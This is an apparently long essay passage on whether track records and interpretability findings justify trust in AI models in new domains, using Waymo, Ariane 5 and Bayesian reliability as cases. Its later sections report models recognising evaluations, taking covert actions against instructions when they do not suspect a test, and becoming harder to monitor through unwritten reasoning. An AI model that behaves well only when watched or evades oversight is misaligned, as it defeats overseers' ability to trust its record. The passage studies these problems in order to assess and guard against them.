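Now suppose that someone moves a model with such a record to a new domain. There is a 10% chance that the new domain differs in a way that matters, and if it does, the model will fail in half the cases there. Otherwise the old record applies in full. The chance of failure on the first new case is

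0.9 × 1/(*n* + 2) + 0.1 × 0.5.

The second term doesn't contain *n*, so a longer record cannot bring the total below 5%. The table compares the effect of a longer record with that of five successes in the new domain.

| Successes in the old domain | Chance that the next new case fails | The same, after five successes in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 0.17% |

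Another 999,000 successes in the old domain reduce the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, while five in the new domain remove most of it. Five successes in a row would have only a 1/32 chance if the new domain were different, so by Bayes' theorem they cut the 10% chance that it is different to about 0.35%.

Five cases are enough in the example only because the model would fail often in a domain that differs. If it failed there in one case in 100, five successes would reduce the 10% only to 9.6%. The model with the longer record would need about 345 successes in the new domain to reduce it to 0.35%. A short trial is therefore likely to expose frequent failures but can easily miss rare ones.

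The example also keeps the 10% fixed as the record grows. That is reasonable if the extra cases are similar to the earlier ones, but successes at several hospitals with different equipment should lower the figure.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Laplace's starting assumption is hard to defend for a car or an aircraft, because engineers know a great deal about the vehicle before anyone tests it. Bayes' theorem lets them use that knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify such a detailed set of probabilities, and an optimistic set could produce the desired conclusion by itself. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the engineers can defend. It then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

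Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study an expert who is confident, but not certain, that a system's failure rate is low. Suppose she is 99% sure that it fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The other 1% could be the chance that it fails every time, so the next use could have about a 1% chance of failing, a thousand times the rate she had in mind. Successful use quickly rules out the most extreme possibilities. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the highest chance of failure on the next use that is consistent with her original opinion is about 1 in 73,000.

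*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of the method to driverless cars. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure, before any road testing, that their cars' death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, the other 10% belongs to a rate just above the human one, because deaths would soon reveal a much higher rate. The odds that the cars are safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. If the human rate is *p* deaths per mile, a death-free record of *N* miles multiplies the odds by about e^(*pN*), so about 69 million miles are enough, compared with 275 million without the engineers' opinion. The method is less favourable once people have died. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that it required 10 to 20 times as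 many miles as the other methods in the example with 43 deaths.

The saving depends on the engineers' 90% figure, which they must support with evidence other than the miles. But the approach is more realistic than assuming nothing is known about a car until it has driven 275 million miles.

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini use the same approach to decide how quickly a company may expand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls their proposal "confidence bootstrapping". A company starts with limited use, and each safe period justifies a longer one. Unlike Roxanne with her petrol gauge, the company can get evidence that its cars are unsafe, because crashes happen whether or not it trusts them.

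To see how this works, suppose that engineers are 90% sure that a car will never cause a serious crash in certain conditions, and they have no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. Let *a* be the chance that a flawed car would have got through the record so far without a crash. If the next stage is *r* times as long as that record, the probability of completing it safely is

(0.9 + 0.1 × *a*^(1+*r*)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × *a*).

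Nobody knows *a*, so the engineers use whichever value makes the result lowest.

| Length of the next stage | Greatest chance of a serious crash during it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the record so far | 0.4% |
| The same as the record so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the record so far | 7.3% |

The figure was 10% before any driving. It falls as the car drives without crashing, because a badly flawed car would probably have crashed already, and a slightly flawed one will probably get through another short stage.

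The table no longer applies if the company sends the car somewhere with snow. A flaw that only snow exposes would not have shown up in the earlier record, so the engineers have as much doubt about snow as they did at the start. Later work extends the method to changes to the car itself, provided its engineers can say how sure they are that the change made it no less safe. If they are 95% sure, no amount of driving with the old version will remove the remaining 5% of doubt.

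### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets companies treat a component as "proven in use" if its operating history shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The history must belong to a specific, documented version of the component. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close to them, and the company must have had a reliable way to detect failures. If the conditions differ at all, the company must analyse the possible effects and usually test for them. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also requires companies to assess changes to a part or to its use.

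The lowest of the standard's four safety levels allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of continuous use. Demonstrating that level with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 hours without a failure. The highest level takes a thousand times as long, which is over 50,000 years for a single unit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the difficulty of demonstrating the highest levels this way is acknowledged in the standard itself as very great.

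The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, shows why the conditions on changes are needed. It carried the same guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but it followed a different flight path and picked up sideways speed much faster. One number became too large for the space the programmers had given it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into the flight. A simulation of the new path would have revealed the problem, but more successful Ariane 4 launches would not have.

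Changing the software raises a similar difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a claim about a driverless car's reliability only if they were run on the same version of its software, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. Engineers can often trace which functions a small change to conventional software affects. But retraining a network can alter nearly all its parameters, and given results like those from D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, a developer will find it hard to argue that the change was too minor to matter.

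### Driverless cars in new cities

Waymo has the longest published record of any driverless-car company. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than people would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles |
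|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Human crash rates vary more than threefold between these areas, while Waymo's highest rate is less than twice its lowest. This is good evidence that Waymo's record on city streets carries over from one American city to another, but it comes from only a few moves. If we count Phoenix as the original domain and the other four areas as successful moves, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-six chance that the next move will fail. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because it ignores everything engineers know about roads. Still, 271 million miles sounds like much more evidence about new cities than four moves provide.

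Outside researchers broadly agree with Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the newest city, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The institute warns that the federal reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies must report crashes but not miles.

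The record provides less evidence about deaths. Its length is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault, and the company says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. The record also combines the results of many software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. This makes sense for estimating the service's effect so far, but it doesn't provide enough evidence for a "proven in use" argument about the current version.

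Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where it has driven much less. It began driverless rides on Californian freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix the following April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. It also describes seven cars near San Francisco that drove between cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. They had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped using freeways, changed the software and began to return on 25 June.

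The incidents continued after the repair. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again, and within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the state as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". If cars had been entering one in every 1,000 closed zones they came to, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct responses in a row at such zones to show with 95% confidence that a repair had lowered the rate, and millions of uneventful miles elsewhere would not count towards that total.

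Meanwhile Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The two findings are compatible because a record contains only the kinds of failure that somebody chose to count. Waymo says the latest incidents on one of these freeways, US 101, involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not have included them. A crash rate leaves out warning signs such as a car driving past road workers without hitting them.

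### Unfamiliar conditions in familiar cities

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* says this happened in San Antonio and the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo's first remedy, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood, which in effect limited them to conditions their track record covered.

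This response is sound, but it works only if the company can tell in time that conditions have changed. A month later, Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. A company can also enter a new domain in a city where it already operates. In November, robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, although Waymo had driven over 80 million miles in the area (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

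*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a car's chance of failure separately for each kind of situation, instead of relying on total mileage. This shows how little evidence a long record may contain about a rare hazard. If one mile in a million were flooded, Waymo's 271 million miles would include about 271 flooded ones. Even if the cars had handled all of those correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they fail on fewer than about 1.1% of flooded miles. Engineers can make this estimate only if they have thought to treat flooding as a separate situation.

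Waymo bases its case for expansion on its release process as well as its mileage. It tests and reviews each new version of its software before release, and it argues that good results on the road build confidence that this process will give similar results in new areas. Arguing from the process's record is reasonable, but that record includes the freeway incidents. Waymo used the process to approve driverless freeway service and, later, a repair that failed. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of how well the process works in new conditions than another 100 million miles on Phoenix streets would be.

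Snow is a further test, because none of the areas in Waymo's published comparison gets much of it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the company is preparing for snow with the same approach it used for rain, fog and sandstorms. Hunt's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) describes the stages in Philadelphia, where people drove the cars in the summer of 2025 and supervised them from December. By March 2026, no car there had carried passengers without a human driver. This staged approach is close to what Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend, as long as the company treats the winter's driving as the start of a new record.

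## Whether explanation and testing work on neural networks as they did elsewhere

Waymo tests its cars to find out how they behave. Researchers who want to know why a network behaves as it does also look inside it for a structure that would explain its outputs, as physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. Both methods have excellent records in physics and biology, but those records may not carry over to trained networks, which are unusual things to study.

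Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the study of neural networks a "strange science" because researchers can read every number in a network, repeat any experiment exactly and change any part at will, whereas a physicist would have to work for such facts. This removes one of van Fraassen's worries about hidden structure, since nothing in a network is unobservable in the way an electron is. But the way the numbers work together might be too complex for a person to follow.

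### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the internal steps that cause it. Each unit, or neuron, in a network outputs a number called its activation. Researchers look for features, the things that patterns of activation represent, and for circuits, the groups of connected parts that compute with those features. They found that one image network detected cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which it had developed in training without anyone specifying them.

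A pattern could go along with wheels without having any effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose someone thinks that a pattern in a skin model represents an irregular border:

- Information: the pattern must differ between lesions with irregular borders and lesions without them, so that people can tell which is which from the pattern alone.
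- Use: if researchers erase the pattern, the model must get worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: if they insert the pattern while the model processes a lesion with a smooth border, the model must become more likely to treat the border as irregular.

### Addition on a clock face

In one of the clearest successes, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and others studied a small network in 2023 that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. After training on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network got nearly all the others right.

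The team noticed that the network's internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. This suggested circles, and they worked out the following procedure:

1. The network turns each input into an angle, as a clock turns nine into 270°, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together, using rules such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. On a clock, 270° and 210° make 480°, which points the same way as 120°, or four o'clock.
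3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. The right answer has no gap, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

On a circle with 113 positions, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to tell them apart reliably. The network does the calculation on several circles at once, going round them at different speeds, and adds up the scores. An answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on another.

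The researchers found these quantities where the explanation implied they would be. The network failed when they removed the waves from its calculations, and did at least as well as before when they removed everything else.

The explanation also helped with a separate puzzle. Early in training the network had memorised its examples but failed on new pairs, and its accuracy on those rose sharply only much later. The team measured the waves throughout training and found that the circular method had been forming gradually, well before the jump. McMullin would call this fertility, and it is good evidence that retroduction can work on a network.

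This evidence comes from a tiny network, though, and a task with an exact rule that people already knew. Nobody has such a rule for recognising a melanoma. The explanation doesn't always apply even to other networks that learn the same task. Ziqian Zhong and others found, also in 2023, that networks with slightly different designs could learn to add by a different method.

### A conjecture about what people can understand

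In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should examine the assumptions behind its explanations. The biggest assumption is that people could understand the explanation if they found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system of the relevant kind, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and they admit that "most" and "the relevant kind" still need exact definitions.

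A list of every multiplication a network does would be a complete explanation, but almost useless. A useful explanation has to be fairly short and use concepts that people can learn. But networks may depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey to a person.

Concepts that people merely haven't learned yet are less of a problem. Lisa Schut and others extracted some unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. But the team had first discarded the concepts that another program could not learn from examples. The result shows that people can learn some of a network's concepts, but it is little evidence of what share they can learn.

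Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability will fail if even the weak principle is false. That seems too strong, since a partial explanation, such as the finding that the wolf model relied on snow, can still be useful. The principle matters more to people who want to be sure they haven't missed anything dangerous.

### The case against

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think researchers should expect mechanistic interpretability to fail. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a choice by adding up the effects of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider neural networks complex systems of the same sort, and think researchers should study such systems at a higher level.

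They also argue that leading models are probably too large for a short explanation to capture. The numbers in such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough to keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation could capture what the model does, the model probably didn't need to be so big. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who pointed out that if simple rules could pick out pedestrians in a picture, somebody would have solved that problem long ago.

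The comparison with weather proves less than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas in terms of its molecules without tracking any single one, so a system with countless parts can have a short explanation if someone finds the right averages. Hendrycks and Hiscott largely accept this. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns spread across many neurons, and report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. Their disagreement is mostly about the level at which to look for structure.

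The argument from size works well against a short account of everything a model does, but less well against explaining one ability at a time. The clock method, for example, replaces a table of 12,769 answers. But short explanations leave out exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that unusual cases are often risky. Hospital B's managers would most want an explanation for the unusual lesions, which a short one is especially likely to leave out.

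Their remaining argument is the field's own record, which they describe as more than a decade of excitement with almost no returns. Some of their cases show explanations failing in ways that should be familiar by now:

- Some saliency maps, which are heat maps like the ones Lee and colleagues made, hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Such a map fails Lipton's tracking test, because it would look much the same whatever the network had learned.
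- One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence. On another collection of sentences, it responded most to a different kind.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, that handled one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

In the last two cases the explanation had a good record in the domain where people had checked it, but that record didn't carry over to the new one. An explanation of a model therefore needs its own premise 2. Someone who uses the explanation to predict how the model will behave at hospital B has to assume that the same mechanism will operate there.

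### Were the failures about networks or about tools?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the problems that made networks look so hard to explain were mostly fixable. Researchers had come to believe in superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. If that were true, they would have to untangle a network before they could study it. Cammarata, who helped produce the early evidence for superposition, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it.

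In InceptionV1, the image network that the field studied first, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons are now easy to interpret. He also thinks that many neurons that can look like random mixtures are explained by how they developed during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never side by side.

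In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but says the two figures aren't directly comparable, and Cammarata agrees that his estimate depends on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to also falls well short of knowing how neurons together produce a decision.

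If Cammarata is right, networks are easier to explain than people thought. It would also mean that the field agreed for years on a wrong explanation of its best-known evidence, which gives some reason to doubt that researchers can tell when they have understood a network.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* offers another reason for hope. An earlier explanation of one language skill involved more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Newer circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day. However, researchers found these circuits in networks they had trained with most of the connections set to zero. Ordinary networks are not trained this way, so the success may not carry over to them.

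### Translating activity into words

Two leading teams have meanwhile adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could directly help to solve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely, but this proved difficult, and the team now favours safety work that could be useful immediately or within six to 18 months.

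This is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it may seem. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real misbehaviour by current models, and a team under that pressure might well put off a full explanation even if it was sure one existed. The difficulty does make it less likely that complete accounts of large models will arrive soon, which matters for anyone whose plans depend on having one. But it doesn't show whether a network can't be explained or just hasn't been explained yet. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, has raised the first possibility, saying that much of the neural-network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

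According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do it, using two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description in ordinary language.
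2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close to the original.

A close match shows that the description carries information about the activations, but the words may not mean what they appear to mean, because two people with a private code could also pass this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards faithful explanations, so they compared the results with other evidence. The descriptions revealed facts about users, such as their occupation, that the model could have inferred from the conversation. AI agents given these descriptions were also better at investigating a model in which researchers had planted bad behaviour.

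The translator and the reconstructor start as copies of the same model and may share its quirks, so checks by unrelated methods are especially valuable. One candidate is the J-lens, which reads out the concepts represented at each layer using calculus instead of a second language model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

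These successes do little to confirm Explanatory Optimism. A translation may show that a model represents the user as a nurse without showing how the model arrived at that or what it will do as a result. The translator is also an opaque learned model with its own track record. Researchers had planted the behaviour in many of the cases in that record, so it may not hold for behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic uses such tools in monitoring its models but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

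### Do findings survive when models grow?

Researchers can test a network without understanding it. But they can only test the models they have, and they often want to draw conclusions about future ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published two posts about this problem in early 2022.

In one, he argued that larger models will behave in new ways. Enough uranium packed together sustains a chain reaction, which a small piece cannot do. Likewise, the language model GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which smaller models could barely do and which nobody had specifically trained it to do. People who only extended existing trends would not have predicted this.

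In the other post, Steinhardt argued that empirical findings nevertheless generalise surprisingly far, even across changes of this kind. He appealed to deep learning's own history and to biology, where larger things also do what smaller ones can't. Biologists worked out much of the genetic code using bacteria, for example, and it is almost the same in whales. He didn't appeal to the success of physics, because physical laws have symmetries that nobody should expect in machine learning. He thought the two posts were consistent because people have to work out which generalisation a finding supports and what might stop it from holding. Norton would agree, and would add that people need facts about networks to work this out.

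Both claims have held up fairly well, with qualifications. Researchers listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and others argued that the scoring method produced some of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
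|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the first column produces a late surge in the second. This makes some surges more predictable, but they are still real, since someone who needs the whole answer gets little benefit from eight correct digits. Similarly, the adding network suddenly began to succeed on new pairs, although the structure responsible had grown gradually. Researchers could see that growth only because they knew what to measure.

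The best support for Steinhardt's second claim comes from overall measures of performance. Before finishing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI accurately forecast how well it would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Particular behaviours were harder to predict. On one test of whether models judge a decision by its wisdom or its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

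People have caught problems by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this more recent method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The method's good record came from models that needed to write more down, so it is a poor guide to models that don't.

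### When a model can tell a test from real use

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. The cars had an excellent test record, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would have lengthened the record without revealing the problem. Researchers discovered it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

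A learned model can behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, because tests usually differ from real use in ways that a capable model can detect. In the hospital example from domain adaptation theory, hospital B's managers trained a second classifier to distinguish the two hospitals' photographs, and the more accurate it was, the less the old record guaranteed. Here the model being tested can itself distinguish tests from real use, and its behaviour may depend on how it classifies the situation.

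There is some direct evidence that models can behave well in a test partly because they suspect it is a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on models that often wrote that they might be in a test. The models took more covert actions against their instructions when the researchers removed such remarks from their reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added them.

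Counting only what models write can also understate how often they recognize tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translations of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity showed signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, although the model hardly ever mentioned a test in most of them. Newer models raise the possibility far more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

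Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test cases and identifies 960 of them as possible tests. If identifying a possible test doesn't affect its behavior, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of cases like these. If its behavior might depend entirely on this, only the other 40 cases show how it behaves when it doesn't identify a possible test, and the upper limit rises to about 7.2%. Even that limit assumes that the 40 cases are typical of real use, and they may be the most routine cases in the set.

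The 96% figure means little without knowing how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it also suspected one in 96% of ordinary conversations, it would not be separating the two domains, and its test record could carry over well. That record is weakest as evidence when the model often suspects a test during tests but rarely does outside them. The figure also doesn't show that suspicion caused the good behavior, and the model may have considered that it was being tested without believing it.

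Medicine and psychology have long dealt with a milder version of this problem, because people also change their behaviour when they know they are being studied. Medical researchers often keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, and psychologists sometimes conceal an experiment's purpose. So testing can work on subjects that react to being tested, but it requires precautions that a physicist measuring a melting point doesn't need.

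AI developers are trying something similar by making tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from records of real work at the company. Anthropic also concedes that its ways of measuring whether models recognise tests are imperfect, and that models may do so more consistently than researchers believe. If they do, a fall in measured recognition could mean either that the tests have become more convincing or that the measurements have become worse.

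Reading a model's internal activity may help separate these explanations by showing which good results came when the model took the situation to be real. The evidence from testing then depends partly on how well interpretability works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method builds each translator from copies of the model it reads, so a new model needs a new translator. The checks on Opus 4.6 support the method, but someone still has to check the next model's translator.
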